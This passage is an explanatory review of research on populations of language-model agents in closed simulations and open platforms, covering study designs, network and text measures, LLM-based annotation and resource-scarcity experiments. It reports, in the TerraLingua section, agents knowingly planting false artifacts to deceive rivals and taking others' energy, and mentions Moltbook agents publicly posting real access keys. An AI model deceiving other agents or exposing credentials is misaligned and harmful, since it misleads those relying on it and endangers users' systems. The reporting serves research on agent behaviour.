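# How closed and open environments shape groups of language-model agents

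## What makes an agent environment closed or open?

Language-model agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose their next action. Since 2023, researchers have put groups of them into shared environments and recorded what the groups do. Some of these environments are simulations that a research team builds, populates and can restart. Others are parts of the ordinary internet, such as a social network or a cryptocurrency market, where the agents deal with people and money that no research team controls. Whether a finding from one setting holds in the other depends on how the two differ, and the words "closed" and "open" cover several differences.

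### Agents, memory and populations

A chatbot waits for a message, produces a reply and stops. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. Software gives the model a description of its situation, the model picks an action (send a message, search the web, walk to another room), the software carries it out, and the result goes into the next description. Nobody has to type anything between steps. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents on one's own computer, uses a timer that by default starts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) is a paper from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in artificial systems. It counts a model as agentic only if it has memory that lasts beyond a single session, access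 to shared tools and skills, and the ability to act unprompted or to ignore a prompt.

The model inside an agent usually doesn't change after training, so the agent's history can affect its behavior only if something records it and feeds it back to the model. This stored text is called persistent memory. In OpenClaw, it is a folder of files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes one file of operating instructions, one with the agent's name and self-description, and one with its checklist. The software inserts all of them into the model's input on every turn, by default truncating any file longer than 20,000 characters. The agent can edit these files, and a sentence added to its instructions on Monday still influences it on Friday.

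The method of studying whole groups goes back to Smallville, a simulated village that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built for *Generative Agents* and filled with 25 agents, each starting from a one-paragraph biography. The full record of what an agent had perceived was too long for the model's input, so the software scored every memory and showed the model the top ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

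A memory's recency, importance and relevance scores each run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Recency decays by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The model first rates importance from 1 to 10 (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking a crush out). Relevance measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the present situation. Two or three times a game day, the software also had the model draw general conclusions from recent memories and store them alongside the rest. When 100 people ranked interview answers for believability, the full design came first and a version with no access to memories, plans or conclusions came last. That version's ranking was not reliably different from that of answers crowdworkers had written in character.

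Smallville's 25 agents also passed news to one another. At the start, one agent, Sam, planned to run for mayor, and another, Isabella, planned a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, eight agents knew about the candidacy and thirteen knew about the party. Park and colleagues checked that the agents hadn't made this up by finding the conversation in which each had heard the news. The number of pairs of agents that knew of each other rose from about 50 to about 222 of the 300 possible, and five of the twelve agents invited to the party came.

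A pattern like this, which appears in the population but not in agents run separately, is a collective effect. News spreading is a simple example. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found a more surprising one in experiments cited by Lee, Bu and colleagues in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), where interacting agents developed strong shared biases that none showed individually. These effects arise because one agent's output becomes part of another's input, and persistent memory keeps it there. Najarro and colleagues compare agents to cells in a body, which are complicated inside but whose joint behaviour depends mostly on how they interact. This comparison has limits. Isabella, for example, received many party suggestions from other agents, rarely said no, and later professed an interest in English literature that was not in her original character. Park and colleagues suspect that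 this came from the training that makes chat models polite and cooperative. Part of what looks like social influence may therefore be the model's own agreeableness, repeated across all 25 agents.

### Simulations and "the wild"

Najarro and colleagues sort recent projects into two regimes. In the closed regime, researchers design a bounded world, often with scarce resources and limited lifespans, and watch what develops. Their example is TerraLingua, a grid world where agents must find food to survive (Paolo and colleagues, *TerraLingua*, 2026). In the open regime, which they call "Artificial Life in the wild", agents interact with people, financial systems and online communities as well as with one another. Their examples are Moltbook, a Reddit-style network where agents post, and Spore.fun, where agents sell cryptocurrency tokens to pay for their own computing.

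Researchers write a simulated environment and can adjust it, whereas an environment in the wild has its own history and continues regardless of the study. Najarro and colleagues expect "potentially far richer" dynamics in the wild as a result, but they base this forecast on a review of a handful of projects, not a measured comparison.

In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue more bluntly against closed simulation. They say that fixed tasks and rigid scoring leave out much of what makes societies interesting, including coalition formation, cultural drift and the breakdown of institutions, and that researchers should welcome unpredictability. Much of this criticism applies to fixed tasks, which a closed world need not have. TerraLingua, for example, is closed but sets no goal for its agents. They can leave artifacts, which are texts that other agents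 can later read, edit or destroy, so the world changes throughout a run.

Unpredictable outside events also make agents' behaviour harder to explain. *Emergence World* is a simulated town that receives live news and weather. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who built it, concede that once outside events reach the agents, nobody can cleanly trace the agents' long-run behaviour to any one feedback loop inside the town. For that reason, researchers can switch the live signals off.

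A less obvious weakness of closed simulations is that their designers give the agents goals, memory and a social setting, all of which encourage social behaviour, as Zerhoudi and colleagues point out. If agents in a simulated village organise a party, the design may explain much of that behaviour.

### The parts of openness

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a matter of degree. It considers digital markets in which agents trade with one another, and defines permeability as how far events inside can affect the outside world and how far outside events can affect the inside. At one extreme, the agent economy is sealed. At the other, agents simply take part in the human economy. The paper separately distinguishes agent economies that people build on purpose from those that grow up unplanned as more firms and households use agents. Tomašev and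 colleagues think the world is drifting towards the unplanned and highly permeable kind.

Permeability can be adjusted, though not easily. A special currency for agents, with supervised exchange into ordinary money, would give people's savings some protection from a crash among agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", usually blamed on automated trading, as a warning of such a crash. However, no one actor controls overall permeability. It results from many separate choices, so lowering it takes coordination. They also write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", which is right for an economy meant to serve people, but they allow for sealed environments for experiments, for example to test agents before release in high-risk sectors. Their argument is conceptual and uses no data from agent markets.

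The same idea applies to environments that are not economies, as long as we specify what crosses the boundary. Six things can vary more or less independently.

Entry concerns who may join the population. Park and colleagues created every resident of Smallville. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that an agent can register on Moltbook with a single request, after which a person verifies the agent by email and a post on X, and that people may read the site but not post. Open entry makes the size of the population uncertain. *Governance by Design* (2026) reports more than 770,000 registered agents within about a week of launch, but about 90,704 active agents over a three-week analysis period.

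Resources are whatever the agents need to keep running, and environments differ in who supplies them. In TerraLingua, food appears on the grid in a pattern the researchers choose. Spore.fun's agents depend on strangers buying their tokens, as Hu and Rong (2025) document in *Spore in the Wild*, so an agent can shut down if traders lose interest.

Rule-writing concerns who sets the rules and who can change them during a run. Agents in Emergence World can pass proposals, some of them irreversible, with 70% of the vote. But the researchers chose that threshold, and the software blocks any action whose preconditions aren't met, whatever the agents have argued. Moltbook, which has belonged to Meta since March 2026, is open in most respects but not in rule-writing. Its agents fetch an instruction file from the platform every 30 minutes and follow it, so whoever edits that file can change the behaviour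 of a very large population of agents within the hour.

Outside information includes news, web pages, prices and messages from people. No environment keeps all of it out, because the model has already learned some from its training data. For example, one agent in the Smallville simulation described her neighbour Adam Smith, an invented character, as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*.

Consequences flow out of an environment when what happens inside it affects people, money or computer systems beyond it. Information can flow in without consequences flowing out. For example, a simulated town can receive real weather data without being able to affect anything outside it. On Moltbook, by contrast, Zerhoudi and colleagues found agents publicly posting access keys to real services.

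Reset is the ability to return an environment to its starting state and run it again. Akkil and colleagues started five worlds from identical conditions and ran each configuration several times. But a reset does not give an exact replay. Park and colleagues chose not to rerun Smallville for each version of the memory system, because the runs would have drifted into different states, making them hard to compare. Researchers cannot reset a live platform, so they can observe only one history.

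On these six parts the five systems compare as follows.

| | Smallville | TerraLingua | Emergence World | Moltbook | Spore.fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | 25 agents written by the researchers; a user can step in as a character | The researchers' starting agents and their offspring | Ten agents per world; new ones only by vote | Any agent that registers and has a person to verify it | Only offspring of existing agents, though anyone may trade or reply |
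| Where resources come from | Researchers pay for the model; agents need earn nothing | Food on the grid | Energy and credits inside the town | Owners' machines and models | Token sales to outside traders |
| Who writes the rules | Researchers | Researchers; agents can write norms but not alter the simulator | Researchers, then agents by vote | The platform's instruction files and owners' private files | Developers, who patch the code, and the platforms the agents use |
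| Information in | Only what a user types | None during a run | Live weather, news and web, with an off switch | Whatever owners and tools supply | Posts on X and market prices |
| Consequences out | None | None | Few; deaths, votes and thefts stay in the town | Exposed credentials | Real money gained and lost |
| Reset | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Emergence World is hard to classify as open or closed. Akkil and colleagues describe it as "not a sandbox", in contrast to Smallville, and they are right about information. But it is about as closed as TerraLingua in terms of entry, resources and reset.

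Users can intervene in Smallville by entering as a visitor, setting a stove on fire by typing that it is burning, or speaking as an agent's "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the words as an order. This is human steering, in which people's intervention produces behaviour that is credited to agents. In Smallville the researchers know when it happens, and the news about the party spread without it. On Moltbook, owners steer their agents through files on their own machines, where outside observers cannot see it.

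Because those files are private, it is also unclear how much Moltbook's agents remember between sessions. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents have no persistent memory across sessions, whereas *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* mentions optional memory files that carry context forward. Given how OpenClaw works, the first claim is probably too strong. Some agents will have a useful memory and others almost none, but public posts do not show the proportions.

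### When does a population count as a society?

Researchers often call these populations "societies". Lee and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, want to reserve the word for populations with four properties. They argue for each property by giving an example that lacks it.

Members need individualised objectives, which they can pursue even when these conflict with the aims of other agents or the system. The objectives may be identical, as when every trader wants profit. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that jointly write software do not qualify, because their separate roles all serve one task. The group also needs rules and governance, meaning shared constraints on what agents may do and see, and some way to settle disputes. The agents must be autonomous, making most of the decisions themselves. High-frequency trading programs are numerous and have objectives and rules, but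 they execute strategies that people wrote, so Lee and colleagues regard them as a society of trading firms. Finally, the group needs scale and complexity, with a large population and sustained interaction. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. A commercial chatbot with a vast number of users does not qualify either, because its many copies form no lasting relations with one another.

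They argue that no existing system has all four. Smallville's agents were autonomous, but there were too few of them and they had no individual objectives. A later simulation, AgentSociety, reached 10,000 agents, but they had cooperative goals and followed rules fixed by the designers. Agents in simulated markets have competing aims, but many of these experiments involve only two agents and a rigid protocol. Moltbook has enough agents, but its public posts do not show how much the agents decide for themselves or whether they have stable objectives of their own.

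Some of these verdicts are firmer than others. Smallville's residents had separate projects, including a mayoral campaign, and at least one neighbour disliked the candidate, but they showed little readiness to act against each other. The verdict on Moltbook is weaker because it rests on missing evidence rather than on a property the agents are known to lack. A researcher with access to the owners' files might find that many agents pass. Lee and colleagues do not assess TerraLingua, Emergence World or Spore.fun. They would presumably consider ten agents per world too few, along with Spore.fun's thirteen recorded offspring, but they give no number at which a population becomes large enough.

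Opening an environment also doesn't bring it closer to being a society in this sense. One of the cases that Lee and colleagues reject is about as open as an environment can be: a crowd of independent agents on the internet, each working for its own user, with no common rules and no way to settle disputes. A sealed simulation could in principle meet all four requirements if it had enough agents and they had something to disagree about.

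## How is collective behaviour measured in each setting?

Researchers study populations of agents in three main ways. The first, which needs a closed environment, is to run a simulation many times and change one factor at a time. The others are to analyse the records of a live platform and to do fieldwork among agents and their users.

### Three research designs

*TerraLingua* uses repeated simulation, running eight versions of its grid world five times each from different random starting points. Six versions each changed one component of the standard world. In one of these, agents could write artifacts but not read them. If its populations consistently turn out differently from those in the standard world, the cause is the agents' inability to read artifacts, since everything else was the same apart from chance. Another version made food plentiful and also lengthened the agents' memory from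 one time step to 20. Because this version differs from the standard world in two ways, the effect of plentiful food has to be measured by comparing it with the version that had long memory and scarce food.

Five runs per version is a small sample, even if each world has hundreds of agents, because agents in the same world affect one another and so are not independent observations. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) stress this problem in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*. Statisticians call it interference, and it invalidates methods that assume independent subjects. It is therefore safest to count each whole run as one observation. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. If two versions did not differ, every run of one would outlast every run of the other by chance 2 times in 252, or just under 1%. The evidence for a difference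 weakens quickly once the two groups overlap.

A simulation like this establishes causes only within its own world and for the model it uses. All eight TerraLingua versions used the same model for the agents. The code, settings and model are public, so another team could repeat the study and should get averages close to the originals. Najarro and colleagues also ask that a result hold when incidental details of the implementation change, which would include the wording of a prompt.

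On a live platform, researchers work from records. The Moltbook Observatory Archive, one of the datasets that Najarro and colleagues review, covers several months and millions of interactions. Such records show what happened, how often and in what order, but are much less useful for explaining why. If one agent posts about a topic the day after another did, it may have read the earlier post, but both may also have read the same news, followed the same instruction file or been told by their owners what to write. Cognizant AI Lab's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026), which promotes TerraLingua as the more trustworthy alternative, reports that people posing as agents wrote a significant part of Moltbook's content. A rule change on a known date can help researchers identify causes, especially if it reaches only some agents, because the others serve as a comparison. Anyone with the archive can repeat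 the analysis, but they cannot rerun the events.

Fieldwork gives researchers more detail but fewer numbers. For *Agents of Chaos*, researchers set up six agents on separate virtual machines, with email, a chat server and permission to run commands. They could read the agents' memory files as well as their messages, so they could trace an incident from the message that started it to the action that did the damage. One well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happens, but it can't show how common the failure is, particularly when the people involved were looking for failures. Repeating the study exactly would require the same models, files and tools, and people who behaved in much the same way. It would be more practical to stage one reported chain of events many times in a closed environment.

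Fieldworkers can also ask an agent why it did something. Najarro and colleagues consider this an advantage over older kinds of artificial life, but warn that the answers can be deceptive or incomplete and need checking against other evidence, such as files and tool calls.

These designs can overlap. In July 2026 Cognizant opened a public TerraLingua world, where anyone with an API key (a code that gives access to a model) can add an agent and choose its name, personality and role. Cognizant AI Lab describes every interaction there as "logged, traceable, and reproducible". The logs should be better than Moltbook's, but "reproducible" describes the original experiments better, because the public world has months of history and outsiders decide what enters it.

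### What would the agents have done apart?

Agents that run on the same model often behave alike without influencing one another. Suppose a model, asked to choose between two names, picks the first 80% of the time. A hundred agents that have never interacted will produce about 80 votes for that name, which looks like a convention. Researchers therefore need a baseline without interaction to detect a collective effect. If interacting populations reach 98 votes, or sometimes settle on the other name, the interaction has affected the agents' choices.

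Ferrarotti and colleagues describe an agent's next state as a function of two inputs:

next state = f(what it observes in the environment, what it receives from other agents)

The baseline removes only the second input. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites work in which groups of two or more agents behaved in ways that the models did not alone. For example, agents in groups of three made more utilitarian moral judgements.

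The baseline also has to match the length of the interaction. Models drift over long conversations, and *Persistent Personas* (2025) points out that studies of two models talking to each other don't separate the effect of length from the effect of having a partner. A fair comparison gives the isolated agent as many turns, filled with neutral text. Agents in TerraLingua's version with unreadable artifacts could still send messages, so it is only a partial baseline that measures what artifacts add to a population that already talks.

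Even a good baseline doesn't show where the behaviour comes from. Ferrarotti and colleagues borrow an old debate in psychology about whether character or circumstances explain how people act. For agents, the "person" is everything the model learned in training, including its assumptions about social life, and the "situation" is the prompt, the history and the other agents. They call for benchmarks that separate the two. In practice, this means varying the model and the setting, both separately and together. TerraLingua varied the setting and the personality traits in the prompt but used only one model, so its results don't show whether a different model's agents would have responded in the same way.

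Populations of agents have shown a range of conventions and degrees of polarisation, which Ferrarotti and colleagues argue could not happen if training on similar data inevitably made models behave alike. They find such uniformity plausible for models in isolation, but if it also held in groups, the situation would explain little. Their argument seems right, though their paper is a proposal, not an experiment, and doesn't estimate how much training and the situation each contribute. They also note that new behaviour may disappear when an agent moves elsewhere, especially without its memory. Socialisation could therefore be tested directly by moving an agent to a new population, once with its memory and once without, and comparing which behaviours persist.

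On a live platform, researchers can't run the agents separately, so they shuffle the data instead. They keep some features, such as how many replies each agent wrote, and randomise others, such as who received them. If a pattern still appears after the shuffle, the features they kept are enough to explain it.

### Four measures and a worked example

Take five agents and draw a link from one to another if the first has ever replied to the second.

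| Agent | Has replied to | Number of agents that replied to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 4 |
| B | A | 2 |
| C | A | 1 |
| D | A, B | 1 |
| E | A, D | 0 |

Reciprocity is the share of links that run both ways:

reciprocity = returned links / all links

Four of the eight links are returned, because A and B have replied to each other and so have A and C. The reciprocity is therefore 4/8 = 0.50.

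The Gini coefficient measures inequality, here in how many agents replied to each one. It is 0 if all agents receive the same and approaches 1 if one agent in a large population receives everything. Counting each pair of agents once,

Gini = (sum of the differences between all pairs) / (n² × mean)

For the five values 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the differences between every pair add up to 18 and the mean is 1.6, so the Gini coefficient is 18 / (5² × 1.6) = 0.45.

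If the eight links are placed at random among the 20 possible ones, each has a 7 in 19 chance of being returned, so the expected reciprocity is 0.37. The expected Gini coefficient is 0.28, and about one random arrangement in twelve is at least as unequal as ours. So far the group looks somewhat reciprocal and somewhat unequal.

A stricter shuffle keeps the number of links each agent sends and receives. Only four arrangements are then possible, and all have a reciprocity of 0.50. Everyone replies to A, so any link from A is returned, and the reciprocity is a by-product of A's popularity. This shuffle can't test the Gini coefficient, because it fixes the link counts used to calculate it. A reported reciprocity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the network and what the shuffle preserved. Among 1,000 agents with 10,000 links, random placement gives a reciprocity of 0.01,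 so 0.10 would be ten times the level expected by chance.

In larger populations, attention often follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most posts get almost nothing and a few get an enormous amount. The usual model is a power law:

share of posts with x replies ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α says how fast large values become rare. If α is 2.5, posts with 200 replies are about 5.7 times rarer than posts with 100, and posts with 2,000 are again 5.7 times rarer than posts with 1,000. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Below 3, the variance keeps growing as more data comes in, and at 2 or below so does the mean, which makes averages misleading. Researchers usually estimate it from the n values above some minimum:

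α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x / minimum)

The choice of minimum affects the estimated exponent, and other distributions can look much like a power law over a short range. Some papers report the exponent for "x or more" replies, which is smaller by 1. A ranking algorithm that shows popular posts first can also produce a heavy tail, so finding one doesn't prove that agents follow one another's taste.

To measure text similarity over time, software turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning, and compares the lists u and v by the angle between them:

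similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two texts' embeddings point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the texts are unrelated. If the average similarity between agents' posts rises from week to week, the agents may be imitating one another or all discussing the same news. A better test is whether an agent's posts move closer to the posts it has read than to unread posts from the same week.

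Ferrarotti and colleagues suggest adding measures from information theory. Entropy measures how varied a population's choices are. With two options, it is 1 bit for an even split, 0.72 bits for an 80 to 20 split, and 0 when all agents choose the same option. Mutual information measures how much one agent's output reveals about another's. They admit that both are hard to estimate for long texts, and agents that share a model will have similar outputs even before they interact.

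### Language models as observers

Some features of a group, such as whether it has a hierarchy, are hard to measure by counting. A single TerraLingua run can also produce thousands of artifacts, so the researchers had a language model, which they call the AI Anthropologist, read the logs after each run. It applies tags from a fixed list that defines each one. Altruism, for instance, means repeated gifts without clear benefit to the giver. For each tag, the model must quote the log and state its confidence, and a second pass checks the tags against the log. The model also scores every artifact's novelty five times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the scores are averaged.

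These precautions reduce random error but do less about consistent bias, since an auditor of the same kind may share the annotator's misreadings and five scorings can all err in the same direction. Some of the rules also skew the results. When an artifact fits two categories, the model must choose the more complex one, which raises the count of "institutions" and "governance". An algorithm also identifies each community before the Anthropologist describes it. It adds up contacts between agents, counting parenthood as much as 20 messages and a theft as much as a gift, so a "community" may be a family or a group of feuding agents.

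The remedy is to compare the model with human coders. *TerraLingua* mentions such a comparison but reports no figure for how often the two agreed, and it acknowledges that the model can misclassify events. The usual figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual test questions, is an example of full reporting on rater agreement. Two people sorted questions into four categories and agreed on 76% of them. Chance would give about 26%, so kappa was 0.68. The model's average kappa with the two people was 0.73, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

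Each tag needs its own check. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of Icelandic blog comments, people agreed closely with each other on which comments expressed sympathy (0.83 on a scale similar to kappa), but the model's kappa with them was only 0.24. The researchers suspect that the people understood "sympathy" more narrowly than the model did. People and models could easily differ in the same way over "altruism" and "creativity".

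Scores for qualities such as novelty need a different test. *CultureConverse* (2026) collected three independent human scores for every item across 1,250 dialogues, then measured how often the model's score came within one point of the human average and whether it tended to be higher or lower. When researchers compare versions of a world, a model that scores every version too high by the same amount does little harm, but one that adds more to, say, the wordier version's scores would create a false difference. TerraLingua's data is public, so an outside team could still run this test, using coders who don't know which version each log came from.

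Even an accurate observer can't replace a baseline. One of the Anthropologist's published summaries describes a false alarm about food that "spread entirely through social learning". Quotations from the log can show that the alarm spread, but only a comparison with isolated agents could support the claim that social learning was the sole cause.

### Comparing agents with people

Comparison with a human baseline tests whether a group of agents behaves as people would in the same position. *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* uses the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which players improvise a story together. The researchers analysed 985 games played by people, then had models play seven games with the same characters, opening scene and turn order as particular human games. These had five to seven players and ran for 69 to 502 turns. On measures computed from the text,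 the models were less creative and more cohesive than people, even when given simple personas.

The researchers call the work preliminary, and seven simulated games is a small sample, regardless of how many human games they are compared with. *Personas in Groups* presents the same games and results, so it isn't independent confirmation. The result also depends on what "cohesion" means. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) counted linking words and found far less cohesion in model-written sessions (0.007) than in those of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play the game (0.105). The findings are compatible because a group can stick together even if few words link its sentences.

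Some studies use larger human baselines. *DEBATE* (2025) collected discussions among 2,792 people in the United States, partly because groups of role-playing agents tend to reach consensus too early. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), people and models played number-guessing games in groups. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, more often in larger groups, but no model did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may play differently.

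None of these comparisons shows what causes a difference. If a single model writes all the players' lines in a game, the lines will sound alike from the first turn, and a measure of cohesion may detect that similarity before the players have had any chance to influence one another.

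## What do agents do when resources are scarce?

Many closed simulations give each agent a limited stock of energy. Every step uses some of it, and the program removes an agent whose stock reaches zero. Researchers call this dying, though it only means that the program stops running the loop that calls a language model. The threat of removal gives agents a reason to compete or to help one another, and lets researchers study whether shortage changes how a group behaves. The effect of shortage is hard to isolate because these simulations also set the agents' goals and memory, and they run on models that companies have trained to be helpful.

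### Food, children and a fixed lifespan

TerraLingua's grid has 50 by 50 cells, and an agent that walks off one side reappears on the opposite side. Each run starts with 20 agents in random positions. Each agent starts with 50 units of energy and has 100 steps to live. In most versions, it also has a random set of personality traits, such as agreeableness and dominance, which its prompt lists as numbers. At each step, an agent receives a description of the cells around it, any messages from nearby agents and a short note it wrote to itself on the previous step. It then picks one action and can also broadcast a message without using energy. The simulator collects the agents' choices and carries them out in random order.

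An agent uses one unit of energy per step and gains a piece of food's value, typically 10 units, by walking onto it. It can also give energy to a neighbour or take any amount of the neighbour's energy. Producing a child uses 50 units, and the child inherits its parent's traits with small random changes. A founding agent that lives for all 100 steps and leaves one child needs 150 units, or about ten pieces of food on top of its starting stock. No founder lives past step 100, so a population can last longer only if its members keep reproducing. A run ends when the last agent dies or at step 3,000.

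An agent can also spend its turn writing a text artifact, which stays in a grid cell for as long as the agent specifies, even forever. Any agent that later stands on that cell reads the text. Artifacts are the main way for information to outlast the agents that found it.

In all eight versions of this world, the agents used a fairly small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025. The table gives averages over the five runs of each version.

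| Version | Difference from the standard world | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Scarce, clustered food; one step of history in the prompt | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Long memory | 20 steps of history | 755 | 2.84 |
| No motivation | No paragraph inviting agents to choose their own goals | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative | A paragraph urging agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
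| Unreadable artifacts | Agents can write artifacts but not perceive them | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Abundance | Plentiful, evenly spread food and 20 steps of history | 419 | 3.70 |
| Artifact cost | Each artifact costs 10 energy | Short | Plotted only |
| No personality | No traits in the prompt | Plotted only | Plotted only |

For the last two versions the researchers plotted the values without stating them, though they describe extinction as rapid when artifacts cost energy.

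Agents in every version shared energy, and the language model that labelled the logs often classed more behaviour as altruistic than as purely individualistic. Conflict, deception and killing were rare, but some agents knowingly deceived others. One wrote in an artifact that food was sparse in the south, and explained in its private reasoning that it hoped to keep others away and have the area to itself.

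Agents sometimes took energy as punishment. Cognizant AI Lab describes a community in which agents pooled food and exchanged energy for more than 35 generations. After one agent began leaving misleading artifacts, others destroyed its texts and took its energy, saying they did so "to discourage disruption". If researchers only counted thefts, they would record this punishment as aggression, though it may have helped the community cooperate for longer.

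### Does plentiful food make agents hostile?

Agents in the abundant version received an average of 0.093 aggression labels each, or about one for every eleven agents, more than in any version except the one with unreadable artifacts. Their communities also had the most labels for dominance and territorial conflict. One agent announced that it had taken 20 units from another and was "continuing to assert dominance in the area". Paolo and colleagues conclude that abundance reduced the pressure to cooperate and left agents free to defend territory, while moderate scarcity made collective strategies more valuable.

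The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion, because the abundant version also gave agents a longer history. Lengthening the history while food stayed scarce cut mean survival from 1,671 steps to 755. Adding plentiful food cut it further, to 419. The longer history alone produced nearly three quarters of the total fall, and with five runs per version, the rest could partly be chance.

The abundant version still has more aggression labels than the long-memory version, but its food is also spread evenly over the grid instead of clustered in a few places. The amount and the location of food could each affect how often agents meet and whether they have anything worth defending. The researchers didn't run a version with plentiful food in the same clusters and one step of history, which would have isolated the effect of quantity.

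The evidence on cooperation is also mixed. Agents in the two long-history versions gave energy away more often than agents in the other six. Agents in the abundant version also interacted frequently, which gave them more opportunities for both gifts and thefts, so aggression per encounter would be a better measure than aggression per agent. The short runs could also affect the results. A population that dies out after 419 steps consists largely of the founders and their near descendants, whose traits are close to random, whereas one that lasts 1,671 steps has had many more generations for traits that hinder survival to become less common.

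### When agents could not read artifacts

Populations that couldn't read artifacts cooperated less than the others but survived longest. Their altruism labels fell to 0.31 per agent and their aggression labels rose to 0.12, the highest of any version. They took energy from one another far more often and split into more communities, about 17 per run, with less division of labour. Some labels had to fall, because "tool use" means the sustained use of artifacts, but the rise in theft shows that the agents' behaviour also changed.

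The researchers suggest that these populations lasted longer because the agents had less text to process. Another possible reason is that theft moves energy between agents without destroying any. A theft can kill the victim, but it can also bring the thief closer to the 50 units of energy needed to have a child. A population with many thefts can therefore survive as long as enough agents keep finding food.

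Readable artifacts can also spread bad advice. Cognizant AI Lab reports that the false alarm about food that the AI Anthropologist described began with one agent's vague warning that "unknown dangers may be present". Other agents rewrote it, and by step 9 an artifact contained an instruction not to approach food. By step 35 the text included a claim that all food areas were fatal. Agents gave each other energy to help write more warnings, and the population starved with plenty of food around it. In another run, two factions spent about 70 steps writing manifestos against each other and recaptured a single marker 31 times, while hardly eating or reproducing. Neither could have happened this way if agents couldn't read artifacts, although they can spread rumours over short distances through messages.

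These stories and the reports from the public TerraLingua world were selected, so they don't show how often shared texts harmed a population. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes a family line that set breeding quotas and recorded its members' "genetic duty" over 117 generations. The two most widely read artifacts in that community were manifestos against the quotas, and some agents refused to reproduce. Agents can evidently leave behind texts that urge others to reproduce or to stop, which matters because every agent in that world dies within a fixed time. Testing whether the texts caused the behaviour would require a matching world without them.

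### When thinking costs energy

In TerraLingua, a step costs one unit of energy whether the model writes ten words of reasoning or a thousand. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, describe a simulation that charges agents for the reasoning itself. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token that an agent generates reduces its energy:

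C = k · T · S^α

C is the cost of one call to the model, T is the number of tokens it generates, S is the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and k is a constant set to 0.015. The exponent α determines how steeply the cost rises with size. At the usual setting of 0.5, the cost rises with the square root of size, so generating 1,000 tokens costs 0.015 × 1,000 × 2 = 30 units for a model of size 4 and 0.015 × 1,000 × 3 = 45 units for a model of size 9.

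Five agents take part in this economy for up to 30 simulated days. Three run on models of size 4, one on a model of size 8 and one on a model of size 9. Each morning the simulator offers 12 jobs, which are multiple-choice exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. The agents first recommend an action for everyone, including themselves, and then each decides independently whether to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle for 10 units. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that correctly solve the same job split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy is deactivated until another agent donates to it.

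Every prompt presents survival as the agent's primary motivation, but the second goal differs between two conditions. In the competitive condition, the prompt reads "Your goal is to maximize your own energy." In the cooperative condition, the agent must maximise the total energy of all agents.

In the competitive condition, all three small agents stayed active for the full 30 days in every run, while the size-8 agent lasted 14.0 days on average and the size-9 agent 5.2. The size-9 agent spent 451 units a day, compared with 127 for one of the small agents. Its tokens were more expensive, but it also generated more of them. At 45 units per 1,000 tokens, it must have generated about 10,000 a day, compared with roughly 4,200 for the small agent. A correct answer to an easy question earned 200 units, less than half of the size-9 agent's average daily spending.

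Hansen and colleagues also set α to zero, so every agent spent 15 units of energy per 1,000 tokens. This halved the rate for the small agents and cut it to a third for the largest. No agent ran out of energy. The size-9 agent now spent 153 units a day, again about 10,000 tokens, and the other four agents' token use also barely changed. The agents could see their energy use per token, so they had the information they needed to economise. In the competitive condition, a two- or threefold difference in this rate had almost no effect on how much they thought.

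Under the cooperative goal, agents began donating, mostly to the two large agents. One small agent spent 29% of its actions on donations and ran out of energy at least once in two of the five runs. The size-8 agent's active time rose to 19.2 days and the size-9 agent's to 10.4. But two of the small agents were active for less time than before, so the group's average total rose only from about 109 to 112 agent-days, out of a possible 150 (five agents for 30 days).

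Hansen and colleagues describe some of this as self-sacrifice. It was also a poor way to pursue the stated goal. In the cooperative condition, the large agents gained only 0.45 and 0.36 units of energy for every unit they spent, so the group lost most of the energy given to them. The small agents' ratios were also below 1, but comparing them with the large agents' ratios is misleading because a donation counts as energy spent by the donor but not as energy gained by the recipient.

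The researchers then removed or changed other parts of the design, one at a time. In the table, a collision means that several agents chose the same job. The first number in each cell is for the competitive condition and the second is for the cooperative one.

| Version | Active agent-days out of 150 | Collisions per run | Hard jobs as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 109 / 112 | 12.8 / 8.6 | 38% / 36% |
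| No size penalty | 150 / 150 | 19.2 / 20.0 | 38% / 44% |
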